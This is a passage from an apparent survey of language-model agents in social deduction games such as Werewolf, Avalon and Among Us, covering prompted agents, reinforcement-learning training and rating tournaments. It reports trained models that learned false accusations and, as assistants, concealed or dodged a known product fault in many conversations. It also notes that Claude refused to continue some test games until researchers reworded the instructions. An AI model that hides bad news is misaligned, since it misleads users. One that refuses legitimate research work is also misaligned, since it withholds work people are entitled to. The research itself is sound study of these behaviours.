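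O'Gara used four OpenAI models, listed here from weakest to strongest on standard tests: GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often the players banished the killer, so a lower figure means the killer did better. Each figure comes from 50 or 100 games.

| Innocent players | Killer: Ada | Killer: Curie | Killer: GPT-3.5 | Killer: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
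| **Curie** | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| **GPT-4** | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared every pair of killers against the same innocent players, and the stronger model was banished less often in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were banished less often than the two GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie, in all 16 comparisons between them. In the other eight, which compare Ada with Curie or GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the stronger model did better only twice. GPT-3.5 was a better killer than GPT-4 on most measures. The evidence therefore supports one large improvement between GPT-3 and its successors, but not a steady rise in skill.

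The stronger models' advantage as killers showed up mainly in the votes of players who had not seen the murder and had to rely on the discussion. More careful murders did not seem to explain the advantage, since an eyewitness was present at 20% of the stronger models' murders and 21% of the weaker models'. This fits O'Gara's view that the stronger models were more persuasive, although the experiment did not test individual lies.

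Discussion helped the innocent players overall. When Curie played every role, they banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without it. When GPT-3.5 played every role, the figures were 43% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance, since each condition had 100 games.

Eyewitnesses already knew who the killer was, so discussion could only mislead them. Curie's eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time with it, so the killer apparently persuaded some of them to doubt what they had seen. Only about a fifth of murders had an eyewitness, so this drop may be based on few votes. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted for the killer. Larger experiments followed in 2024, using the text version of Among Us in *AMONGAGENTS* and matches in Werewolf Arena.

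### From fixed prompts to improved strategies

In these early systems, agents followed instructions that people had written. By 2024, researchers were looking for ways to let agents improve their own strategies.

In *Strategist*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2024) had a language model write strategies for Avalon. For moves, it wrote a short program that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Monte Carlo tree search, which earlier Resistance agents relied on, then used those estimates to look ahead. For speech, the model wrote a worksheet of questions for the agent to answer before talking, such as whom it suspects and how it could cast doubt on them without accusing them outright.

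The agents then played each other with these strategies. The researchers' system picked out positions where the program's estimate had been furthest from what the search found, and the model suggested improvements. Each suggestion joined a queue, and the system chose which one to try next by its score:

score = average improvement so far + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of attempts across all suggestions, n is the number with this suggestion, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for suggestions the system has rarely tried, so the system does not settle too early on the first one that works.

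The resulting agent beat an adapted version of Recursive Contemplation by 61.1% to 38.9%. It also won more often than a version of DeepRole, 44% to 33%, but both had only 160 practice games. This second comparison tests how quickly they learn and provides little evidence about the fully trained DeepRole.

Ten people then played 30 six-player games, with one person and five agents in each. The people won 36.7% of the time and the agents 33.3%, a difference far too small to be meaningful in so few games. The people rated the agents better than humans at hiding their roles, but worse at reasoning and cooperation. Human players' voting patterns varied by role, but the agents' looked much the same in every role, which would help Merlin in particular to stay hidden.

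*Learning to Discuss Strategically* concentrates on the choice of what kind of thing to say. It begins with a three-player game of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, with two wolves and a Robber who may swap roles with one of them at night. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Without discussion, there is an equilibrium in which the Robber always wins. With discussion, the Robber's expected result in the equilibria that the paper describes is

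1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

where α is the probability, at most 1/2, that the wolves give to the Robber not having swapped. If they think this is an even chance, the Robber still gets 1. If they put it at one in three, the Robber gets only 0.25. In these equilibria, the Robber's result depends only on what the wolves believe about the swap, whatever the Robber actually did.

For larger games, the researchers defined six tactics: honest and deceptive versions of giving evidence, accusing and defending. They trained a small program to choose among these tactics, using reinforcement learning on records of GPT-4's games. The language model, which stayed unchanged, turned the chosen tactic into a speech.

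The agent played one seat in a five-player game, with 30 games for each version. Against players based on Google's Gemini, it won 40% of games with no set tactic, 37% with random tactics, 62% when the language model chose the tactic and 70% when the trained program did. Against GPT-4 players, the figures were 32%, 32%, 37% and 50%. Choosing a tactic deliberately seems to help, but 30 games are too few to show how much the training added. Later researchers trained the language model itself, as in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), which used One Night Werewolf, Werewolf and Avalon.

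### The early failures and what changed

Evil players in AvalonBench often revealed their roles. One praised a proposed team as "a good choice for Evil". The prompts may have made this worse, because they advised players to keep their identities secret but also told them not to "pretend to be other roles", which an evil player has to do.

Recursive Contemplation dealt with this by checking each speech before the agent gave it. By 2025, the more advanced models needed less help, and *Verbal Werewolf* (2025) describes Seers who were cautious about sharing what they knew. Knowing when to share it remained difficult. In the Werewolf contest of *Game Arena* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning made their side less likely to win when they played the Seer, perhaps because they could not share their results without attracting suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview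 did well on both sides.

Recent models still show signs of their roles, though fainter ones. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 150 Chinese-language Werewolf games played by 12 models in *Tells of a Lying Machine*. The wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than ordinary villagers did, and language models acting as judges were 61% to 70% accurate. Cui and colleagues did not check which statements were false, so these signs indicate a player's role but not necessarily that the player was lying.

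Agents in the study by Xu and colleagues forgot some events and invented others. When the researchers left the important messages out of the prompt, agents treated dead players as alive and forgot roles that others had revealed. Even with the full prompt, a villager began one discussion by saying that Player 1 had been quiet during the night, when nobody could have heard anything.

Later models can handle far more text. Those in *AVCORP* (2026), a test of spotting deception, could write up to 32,768 tokens in a single round, eight times what the standard GPT-3.5 could read. Researchers also began to check systematically for invented events. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to look for them in Avalon messages, after the model matched human labels on about 95 of 100 examples. The Werewolf agent in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*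 (2026) first chooses a structured claim, true or false, such as a role or a Seer's result, and then puts it into words, much as the AIWolf programs did.

**Believing an accuser or a persuasive opponent.** Wang and colleagues saw an ordinary good player accept the Assassin's argument that a team needed an evil member for "balance". The eyewitnesses played by Curie in O'Gara's study may have made a similar mistake. Xu and colleagues thought their agents trusted others on the basis of evidence, so the problem was not universal.

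In *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, agents rate each player's possible roles and give reasons before deciding whom to support or attack. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much an accusation changes a listener's beliefs about the accuser and the accused.

The strongest models of late 2026 are much harder to fool. In *AVCORP*, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct final verdict in 72% of 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 56%. Naming two suspects at random would be correct 16.7% of the time. Claude at first refused to continue 16 of the games, and completed the test only after the researchers reworded instructions that mentioned its reasoning. Agents built on older models still struggle. The best agent in *CaM-Wolf* (2026), based on Qwen2.5-72B, identified only 32.6% of the other players' roles after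 two rounds of discussion.

Some agents repeated stock phrases. In one AvalonBench discussion, two good players endorsed the leader's team in identical sentences. In a game that Xu and colleagues printed, both wolves and a villager said that they had no "clear suspicions yet". Such speeches give the other players almost no useful information. Making the speech more natural did not make the agents play better. When Wang and colleagues asked their agents to talk like people, the agents' win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and it fell to 70.0% when they also had to think like people.

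*Verbal Werewolf* reports that more capable models adapt better to the state of the game, but training can make models repetitive again. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), trained villagers repeat their Seer's speech word for word and then vote out a werewolf together. One villager, Shirley, even repeats a sentence about other players targeting Shirley. The copying may help the villagers vote together, and it could also help them recognize each other if the wolves do not join in. The trained model also copies other players in Chameleon, a game in which one player must blend in without knowing the secret word. In one case, it repeats an innocent player's clue and accusation, and the group votes out another innocent player.

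## Training language models by reinforcement learning, from 2023

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself or a small program that chooses for it. The obvious reward in a social deduction game is the result, because the rules determine who won and nobody has to judge the play. But it is hard to tell from the result which of the players' many decisions were good, so most researchers who trained agents for these games added other rewards or replaced the result.

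### One result for dozens of decisions

A seven-player game of Werewolf that lasts two days contains ten speeches and ten votes, as well as the choices made at night. Training on the result alone provides only one bit of feedback for all these decisions, which is whether the village won. The credit assignment problem is the task of working out how much each decision contributed to the result.

In the false-Seer example, Bram told the truth about his role and the village voted out Cora anyway. If the wolves win, training on the game's result makes Bram's honest report less likely next time. If Gwen guards the right player and the village recovers, training rewards Ada's mistaken vote against Cora.

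Such errors average out only over many games. If one kind of speech raises the village's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 5,000 games with the speech and 5,000 without it, and a language model has to write every speech in all of them.

### Choosing among proposed actions

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* kept the language model unchanged and trained a much smaller network to choose its actions. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, wanted to correct the model's bias towards certain actions. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 explained every time that the best strategy is to choose at random, but it still favoured Rock. In Werewolf, a prompted agent similarly tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, which a Doctor could exploit by always protecting that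 player.

At each turn, GPT-3.5 estimates the other players' roles and proposes three different actions. The network gives each proposal a probability. During training, every winner gains 100 points and every loser loses 100. Players also earn smaller rewards during the game, such as 5 points for the wolves when they kill someone, 5 for a Doctor who saves somebody, 2 for a Seer who finds a wolf and 1 for a player who votes for a wolf. These rewards are small enough that a wolf can give some up to win. One trained wolf voted against a partner whom the others already suspected.

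In each training game, the network controlled four seats. The other three went to earlier versions of the network or to prompted agents with set styles, such as a quiet wolf or a Seer who reveals results early. When the finished agent played both sides, the village won 30% of games and the wolves won 70%. When GPT-3.5 picked from its own three proposals, it won 23% as the village and 61% as the wolves against the finished agent, about the same as when it proposed only one action. The network's choices therefore seem to have mattered more than the extra proposals.

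A 30% win rate for the village is well above chance. By the recursion used earlier, a seven-player village that votes at random and has no Seer or Doctor wins about 8% of games. When the trained villagers had to stay silent, they won only 6% of games, so their advantage over chance depended on talking.

The researchers also recruited 160 people to play in groups of six with one agent. The trained agent won 52% of its games, the same as a human playing in its place, while a prompted agent won 42%. Each figure averages 100 games as a villager and 100 as a wolf, with standard errors of six to eight points, so the test could easily have missed a ten-point gap between the trained agent and people.

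The network also worked with models it had not trained with. Against the finished agent, it raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35% and those of two much weaker models by 5 and 10 percentage points.

### Turning speeches into a small set of moves

A network that picks from three proposals cannot pick a good speech that the language model never thinks of. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, therefore retrained the language model as well. Some of them had built the earlier agent. Their method repeats three steps:

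1. **Group the speeches.** Llama-3-8B plays 1,000 games against itself, writing three candidate speeches at each turn. An embedding model turns each speech into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a clustering program groups similar lists. Wolves begin with three groups and other roles with two. Each later round adds one group.
2. **Solve the smaller game.** The researchers replace every speech with the number of its group, which leaves a game with a limited set of moves. They then apply counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind DeepRole, with neural networks to estimate the regrets.
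3. **Retrain the model.** The regrets determine which of the three candidate speeches was better. Direct preference optimization then adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to write the better speech and less likely to write the worse one.

The paper states that a speech with lower regret is better, but under its formula higher regret should be better, because it means the player would have gained by choosing that speech more often. This may be a wording error, since the agents did improve.

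A win earns 300 points and a defeat loses 300. A villager also gains 20 points for a correct vote and loses 20 for an incorrect one, so a vote counts for far more relative to winning than it did in the earlier system. Surviving a round earns 5 points.

Over three rounds of training, the model's win rate against the final version rose from 18% to 27% as the village and from 54% to 73% as the wolves. In the first round, wolves gave away their role in one group of speeches. That group later disappeared, and new groups emerged in which wolves invented Seer results or defended a partner. Seers began to ask the whole village to vote for the same suspect.

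The gain over the earlier Tsinghua agent is less certain. Against the same opponents, that agent won 25% of its games as the village and 69% as the wolves, two and four points less than the new agent. Xu and colleagues give margins of error of around ten points for these figures.

### Judging each reply separately

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, made the feedback more specific by judging individual decisions. They first trained versions of Qwen2.5 to imitate seventeen experienced players, who had recorded 331 nine-player games and the reasons for their actions.

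The model trained by imitation then played with a mixed pool of others, including GPT-4o and Claude. The researchers labelled its replies desirable or unacceptable in three ways. They used fixed rules for votes and night actions, so that poisoning a wolf was desirable and splitting the village's vote was unacceptable. They judged speeches by the vote, assuming that a player who was voted out had probably spoken badly. They also used GPT-4o to check speeches for contradictions and invented events. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the "KTO" of the title, can learn from replies labelled one at a time. Direct preference optimization would need two replies to the same situation, and each situation in these games usually occurs only once.

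The researchers tested the effect of credit assignment by training the smaller, 14-billion-parameter model in two ways. Both versions started from a model trained by imitation, which won about 50% of its games. Training with a label for each step raised the average win rate to 54.5%. Labelling every action in a won game desirable and every action in a lost game unacceptable lowered it to 45.8%.

The larger model, with 72 billion parameters, had an average win rate of 61% across all opponents, or 63% excluding its 50% against itself. But it won only 51% against the smaller model trained by imitation, which had not gone through the second stage of training.

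The trained model won 12 of 20 games against teams of people who had each played over 1,000 games. With so few games, its true win rate could be between about 36% and 81%. The human players also had to say whether each other player was a person or an AI. They were right 48.9% of the time about the trained model, roughly the rate expected from guessing, and 76.6% of the time about GPT-4o. They were right only 53.0% of the time about the model after imitation, before its second stage of training, so most of its resemblance to people came from imitation.

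Ye and colleagues then replaced the Guard with a Hunter, who can shoot another player when eliminated. Without further training, the large model lost most of the advantage it had in the version it had trained on. It averaged 56.3%, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o, and lost to GPT-4o in their direct match.

### Rewarding listening and speaking

Labelling each reply requires hand-written rules or another model's judgement. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that needs neither of these, nor any games played by humans. It works because whoever runs the training knows who the impostor is.

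The Stanford researchers built a text version of Among Us on a grid of rooms, with one impostor. Crewmates receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. During each meeting, the program also asks every crewmate, before the discussion and after each message, whom they would vote for at that moment. The answers have no effect on the game but provide two further training signals:

- **Listening.** The model learns to name the true impostor after each message it reads.
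- **Speaking.** A message earns reward according to how much it raises the total probability that the other crewmates assign to the true impostor.

Suppose three listeners suspect the real impostor with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 25%, and a message changes these to 45%, 40% and 20%. The total rises by 30 percentage points, and the speaker is rewarded for the increase immediately, even if the crew later loses. By contrast, Aitchison and colleagues' deception bonus rewarded a player for moving others' beliefs away from the truth.

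The two signals depend on each other, because a useful message gets no reward if the listeners cannot interpret it, and listeners learn little from useless messages.

The crewmates won about twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. They learned to accuse players directly and give evidence, and they remained effective against impostors that adapted to them. The speaking reward depends on whom the other players come to suspect, not on whether the evidence is true, so an invented sighting of the real impostor would earn as much as a genuine one.

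### Two results that seem to conflict

Two studies from late 2026 returned to using only the win or loss as the reward, and reached different conclusions. In October, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reported that training on game results alone was unreliable. The model in training played one seat, in a role that changed from game to game, while models that were not being trained played the other seats. It received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

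In Werewolf the average reward peaked near 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Avalon it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, and in One Night Werewolf it ended close to where it started. The best result was in Secret Hitler, another hidden-role game, at about 0.63.

The model learned much more reliably when it was rewarded for working out roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at assigning Avalon players to the right side rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. If these were five-player games, the model started below the 0.60 it would have scored by calling everyone good. All four repeated runs of the Werewolf version improved, by 15 to 36 points. The model also learned to use evidence as the game went on. In Avalon, its accuracy rose by 13 points at the first mission but by nearly 40 at the second and third.

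The researchers, led from Peking University, tested persuasion in a similar way. Other players voted on an Avalon team, read the trained model's message and voted again, so the researchers could see how the message changed the votes. After training, all five models were better at getting the intended result, by 11 to 21 points.

In Avalon, the model did learn one role, the Assassin, from the game's result alone. Its reward rose steadily when it always played the Assassin, but not when it always played any of the other three roles. The Assassin's result depends heavily on one decision, guessing who Merlin is, so the credit is divided among far fewer decisions. The trained Assassin gave short, agreeable replies for most of the game and concentrated its effort on the final guess.

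In November, *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* reported large gains from rewarding a model only for the results of its games. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fujitsu trained Qwen3-4B on a six-player Werewolf game and two word games, Undercover and Insider. They first trained it to imitate stronger models' turns from games those models had won. They then rewarded it only for the result of each game, with a small penalty for replies that the program could not read.

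Imitation raised the model's win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B on these three games from 33% to 57%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 81%. On three games the model had never trained on (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon), imitation barely changed the win rate, from 39% to 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 54%.

### What could explain the difference

Part of the disagreement may come from small samples. The October figures for Werewolf, 0.88 and 0.38, are 7/8 and 3/8 after rounding, and the Secret Hitler figure is 5/8, which would fit an average over eight games at each training step. If so, a player with a constant 50% chance of winning would win at least seven of the eight games about once in 28 steps. The Werewolf curve would then be evidence that the model did not improve steadily, but not that it learned a skill and then lost it.

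In the November study, the researchers dealt 36 games for each update and played each deal eight times, for a total of 288 games. The program scored each result by subtracting the average of the eight replays and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of the eight were wins, for example, each win counted as +1.73 and each loss as −0.58. This removes much of the luck of the deal, since all eight replays share the same roles and seats. However, every turn in a replay gets the same credit, so the scores don't show which sentence won the game.

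The October study also used group relative policy optimization, with groups it describes as coming from "the same or comparable" game conditions, so replays alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The number of games may matter more. The November model had played nearly 52,000 games by the main checkpoint, after 180 updates, though it had already reached 68% on the trained games after 40 updates, or about 11,500 games.

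Prior imitation may also have helped, though nobody ran the November training without it. A model that loses all eight replays of a deal learns nothing from them, because there are no differences in outcome to compare. At a 10% win rate this happens on 43% of deals, and at 57% it almost never does. But the October model started with a 23% win rate in Avalon, at which it would lose all eight replays on only about one deal in eight, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

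The November paper's imitation stage also depended on game results, since it used only turns from won games. This worked, whereas a similar selection made the model in *Multi-agent KTO* worse. In the November paper, the model copied stronger players and was not trained to avoid the losers' turns. The *Multi-agent KTO* model had already learned from experts, and the selection trained it to avoid everything it had done in a lost game, including its good moves.

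The two studies also measured different things. The October curves show how often a side won when one of its players was learning and the others were untrained. In the November tests, the trained model played every seat on its team, so any improvement could affect several players' speeches and votes at once. The same model would probably look weaker by the October measure.

The October researchers achieved much larger gains when they, too, trained a whole side. They rewarded correct role guesses, influence over votes and intermediate events, but not the final result. The win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained village beat wolves played by nine different models in 72% to 96% of games. But the intermediate events included voting out a wolf, which is how a village wins, so the reward was less separate from winning than described.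 The researchers also changed the reward and the number of trained seats together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

The evidence fits the view that models can learn these games from results alone if there are enough comparable games, and that more specific rewards help them learn more from each game. Neither study tested this directly, which would require starting from the same model, training the same seats for the same number of games and changing only the reward.

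### Unseen games and opponents

The 54% on unseen games is the best result from a training process whose results varied a good deal. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers repeated the main run, the model again reached 81% on the games used in training. On the unseen games, it reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below the untrained model. The researchers had also chosen the main run's checkpoint based on its performance on those same unseen games.

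Ten further runs with half as many games per update give a fairer idea of what to expect. At a stopping point fixed in advance, they averaged 75% on the trained games and 45.8% on the unseen ones. Every run beat the imitation stage's 39.7% on the unseen games, but the average gain was about six points instead of fifteen.

Performance also depended on which seats the model controlled during training:

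- **One seat.** The learning model played beside frozen copies of itself from the imitation stage, against Gemma. This is the version that reached 81% and 54%.
- **A whole team.** It did equally well on the trained games, at 80%, but stayed near 47% on the unseen ones.
- **Both teams.** Self-play reached 69% on the trained games and 43% on the unseen ones after 40 updates. Near update 90 it collapsed, and the model wrote until it hit the length limit. A restart ended the same way.

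A team that learns together can settle on habits that work only among its own members, which might be why training a single seat transferred better. But each method had only one main run, and a rerun of the single-seat version fell to 38%, so their ranking on unseen games is uncertain. The evidence that self-play is weaker than training with varied players is stronger. The first Tsinghua agent did slightly better after training with a varied population, and in *Multi-agent KTO* the model that trained only against itself averaged 48%, compared with 53% for the one that trained with a mixed pool of players.

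Qwen3-4B showed a clearer limit against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it never played in training. The table gives its win rate across all six games against that model and against Gemma.

| Stage | Majority side against Gemma | Majority side against Qwen3.8 | Hidden side against Gemma | Hidden side against Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.1% | 30.8% | 45.8% | 26.7% |
| After imitation | 44.4% | 40.8% | 51.9% | 37.5% |
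| After 180 updates | 61.1% | 57.2% | 74.4% | 37.5% |
| After 240 updates | 66.4% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 35.6% |

The skill the model gained by reinforcement learning carried over almost completely to the new opponent when it played on the majority side. Its gain of more than 22 points against Gemma on the hidden side did not carry over at all, apparently because it had learned tactics that worked on Gemma specifically.

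### What the trained agents did differently

The majority side mainly learned to act together. In Werewolf, Seers announced their inspections in 63% of speeches after 180 updates, up from 35% after imitation alone, and the share of rounds in which all villagers voted alike rose from 35% to 64%. The whole village voted for a wolf on the first day in 37 of 60 test games, up from 15 after imitation alone, and won 36 of those 37. In the unseen games, the share of votes that landed on hidden players rose from 47% to 64%.

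Some of this coordination was copying. The share of speeches that nearly repeated an earlier one rose from 19% to 43%, and a language model that judged the players rated them less believable. The October study showed a similar imbalance. Raters scored its trained Werewolf players higher than untrained ones for strategy (2.38 against 1.21 out of 5), but the gain for playing like a human was smaller and could have been due to chance. The paper describes the raters as people, although one of its checks implies that the model Qwen3.7-Plus supplied at least some of the ratings.

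Longer training caused other problems. Between 180 and 240 updates, the November model improved from 81% to 86% on the trained games but fell from 54% to 45% on the unseen ones. In Resistance, the share of missions its spies sabotaged fell from 98% to 60%, and their wins fell from 52 of 60 games to 27. In one game where the model played the Chameleon and had to guess the secret word, it said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed its own clue.

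Reinforcement learning changed how hidden players deceived others. They accused players they knew to be innocent in 34% of speeches, up from 22% after imitation learning, while knowingly false statements of fact fell from 13% to 8%. False accusations are safer because the public record seldom disproves them.

A similar shift appeared outside the games, when the researchers tested the model as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. It told outright falsehoods in 47% of conversations after imitation training and 31% after 240 updates. The share in which it concealed or dodged the truth rose from 27% to 45%, while the fully truthful share stayed at about a quarter.

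## Tournaments that rank language models, from 2024

A win rate against a single opponent can mislead. The Carnegie Mellon and Fujitsu researchers trained hidden players that got much better at beating Gemma but no better at beating Qwen3.8. Tournaments reduce this problem by having many models play one another and combining the results into a ranking.

The usual rating methods come from chess, where two players meet on nearly equal terms. In Werewolf, teams win and lose, and one side may start with a large advantage. With eight players and no special roles, the wolves win about 77% of games without any skilled play, so a model that always played the wolves would look excellent. Organisers therefore have the models swap sides. Many also fill each team with copies of one model, so that each game is a match between two models.

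### Werewolf Arena

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) describes an early tournament of this kind, with three of Google's Gemini models and three of OpenAI's GPT models. Each game had eight players, including two wolves, a Seer and a Doctor, and players competed for the right to speak.

Before each turn of the debate, every player bids from 0 to 4. A bid of 0 means that the player would rather listen, 1 that it has general thoughts, 2 that it has something specific to add, 3 that it urgently needs to speak, and 4 that someone has addressed it directly. The highest bidder speaks. If players tie, the program draws one at random, with better odds for anyone the last speaker mentioned. A debate lasts at most eight turns.

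Bidding lets an accused player answer at once. The bids also show which players were under pressure. When a Seer exposed Ginger as a wolf, Ginger and her fellow wolf Jackson both bid 4, while everyone else bid 0 or 2.

Each pair of models from the same company played ten games, five with each model as the wolves. Every model also played five games against itself, and the best model from each company then met in a ten-game final. The total was 100 games. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the other two Gemini models both as the wolves and as the village, and GPT-4 finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o. In the final, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than GPT-4, especially as the village. GPT-4's wolves spoke 3.13 times per round, compared with 1.75 for Gemini's, and the Gemini villagers often found the GPT-4 wolves' long, indirect speeches suspicious. Much stronger models have since replaced all six.

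Bailis and colleagues considered the game balanced because, when five of the six models played against themselves, each side won between 40% and 60% of the games. Each of these models played only five such games, so each side won two or three. A single model would produce that result nearly a third of the time even if the wolves' true win rate were 77%. The 25 games together make such a large advantage unlikely, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

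In a simulation from the same paper, the village won only 1.2% of games when players exchanged no information, compared with the 23% it would win with no special roles if a lottery decided each exile. This is probably because exiling someone requires a majority, which players voting independently at random rarely produce. Much of the benefit of talking could therefore come from agreeing on whom to exile, whether or not the choice is right.

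The researchers also compared how the models handled the Seer's dilemma. GPT-4's Seers waited longer to reveal what they knew than Gemini 1.5 Pro's did. The village voted out the wolf after 67% of GPT-4's correct accusations and 55% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, and Bailis and colleagues attributed GPT-4's higher rate to its timing. But the older Gemini Pro usually revealed earlier than either, in the first round, and the village voted out the wolf after 75% of its correct accusations. These percentages come from a handful of cases (55% would fit six out of eleven), which is too few to show when a Seer should speak.

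### Elo ratings and Foaster's benchmark

An Elo rating puts any number of players on one scale. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 430 points above its opponent should win 92% of games, because 1/(1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 0.92. With a 200-point lead, it should win 76%.

In the traditional Elo system, ratings change after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points, where E is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K sets the size of the change. The loser's rating drops by the same number. If K is 32, a favourite with a 92% chance of winning gains 2.5 points for a win and loses 29.5 for a defeat. The ratings settle once the models win about as often as the formula predicts.

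Unequal sides distort the rating scale. If the wolves win 77% of games between equal models, playing as the wolves is worth 211 points. A model rated 211 points higher than its opponent would then win half its games as the village and 92% as the wolves. Its average would be 71%, which a calculation that ignored the sides would convert to a gap of only 155 points. Swapping sides therefore keeps the two models in the right order but makes them look closer than they are. A separate rating for each side avoids this and also shows which side a model plays better.

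Foaster, a French startup, published separate ratings for wolves and villagers in its 2025 benchmark, which the technology news site The Decoder described. Seven models played six-player games with two wolves and four villagers, including a Seer and a Witch, and the players elected a mayor before play began. Each pair of models met ten times, which makes 210 games. (The Decoder gives ten games per role, but that would make 420.)

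OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 1,492 points, winning 58 of its 60 games (96.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was second with 1,261 points and 38 wins, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B came last with 980 points and 9 wins. An overall score doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled as a villager but got worse at manipulating the village as a wolf, with its success rate falling from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second. GPT-5's rate stayed at 93%.

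The published Elo ratings understate GPT-5's lead. They imply a win rate of about 87% against the other six models, ten percentage points below its actual rate. The seven ratings average exactly 1,200, which suggests that every model started there. Sixty games each may have been too few to move the ratings as far apart as the results justified.

### How many games a ranking needs

The standard error of a win rate p after n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate of 50% and ten games, that is about 16 percentage points. Two equally good models would finish a ten-game match 7–3 or with a wider margin about a third of the time. The Werewolf Arena final had ten games, and Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few games for statistical significance. Results for one side are even less certain, because five games leave a standard error of 22 points.

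Fixing a win rate near 50% within five points either way, at the usual 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2

or 385 games. Foaster's seven models form 21 pairs, so it would have needed 8,085 games to measure every pairing this precisely.

A ranking needs fewer games because it pools each model's results against all its opponents. GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games, which puts its true win rate against this group between about 89% and 99%, so its first place is secure. For a model that wins about half of its 60 games, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, or roughly 45 Elo points. Only 58 points separated the four models from third to sixth place, so luck could easily have decided their order.

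### One model per team or a mixed table

When one model fills a whole team, it is clear which model earned the result, but every wolf then writes in one style and every villager in another. Bailis and colleagues noticed that both finalists seemed able to recognise the other team by its style. They thought this especially helped Gemini's villagers, because GPT-4's wolves talked so much. A villager that recognises its own copies can identify its teammates without working out who is lying. This format also doesn't test how well a model cooperates with other models.

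At a mixed table, style no longer reveals a player's side, but each model has much less influence on the result. Suppose replacing one villager with a better model raises the village's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and replacing all of them raises it to 75%. It takes 16 games to detect the larger change at two standard errors and 400 to detect the smaller one.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition with mixed tables, held as part of the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. In its social deduction track, six agents played each game of Secret Mafia, a version of Werewolf that may include a doctor and a detective. One division was for open-weight models with fewer than nine billion parameters, and the other had no size limit. The final stage had 55 entrants and 882 games, and the organisers required each entrant to play at least 50.

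The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that can handle teams with changing members. It stores an estimate of each agent's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It predicts the result of a match from the combined skill of each team, then adjusts every player's estimate according to how surprising the result was. The most uncertain estimates change the most. An agent's rating therefore falls only slightly when its team loses if its partners already have low ratings.

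However, TrueSkill does not account for why a team won, and blunders decided many of these games. At least one player broke the rules in 444 of the 882 games, or 50.3%. Players tried 45 times to protect somebody who was already dead. The program corrected some errors, but others were fatal, so an agent could rise in the ranking by playing legally while others failed. The organisers call this an "error-survival confound" and trace much of it to a few models that made unusually many mistakes.

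The two divisions' scores are not comparable either. RLGaming won the small-model division with a score of 27.2, and Phoebus won the unrestricted division with 13.9. The small models mostly met others with similar ratings, while the unrestricted ones played a broader pool that included the organisers' baseline agents. The organisers have released a fixed set of opponents so that later entrants can be compared with one another. These opponents were chosen from small-model finalists that caused few errors, and they come with a schedule that balances the roles.

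Entrants' own tests suggest that agents had the most room to improve as villagers. One team raised its agents' win rate as villagers from 16% to 60%, while their win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. Another team gave its agent a module for memory and deduction, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. It rose to 45% only after the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model.

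### Copies, equilibrium ratings and Game Arena

A model's Elo rating also depends on which other models enter. Suppose model A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. Each wins half of its games overall, so all three have the same rating. If an exact copy of B enters, A has another easy opponent and its average win rate rises to 60%, while C has another hard one and falls to 40%. A now ranks first, although no model plays any differently.

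Real tournaments contain near-copies of the same model, because companies release several versions at once. The seven models in Foaster's tournament included GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

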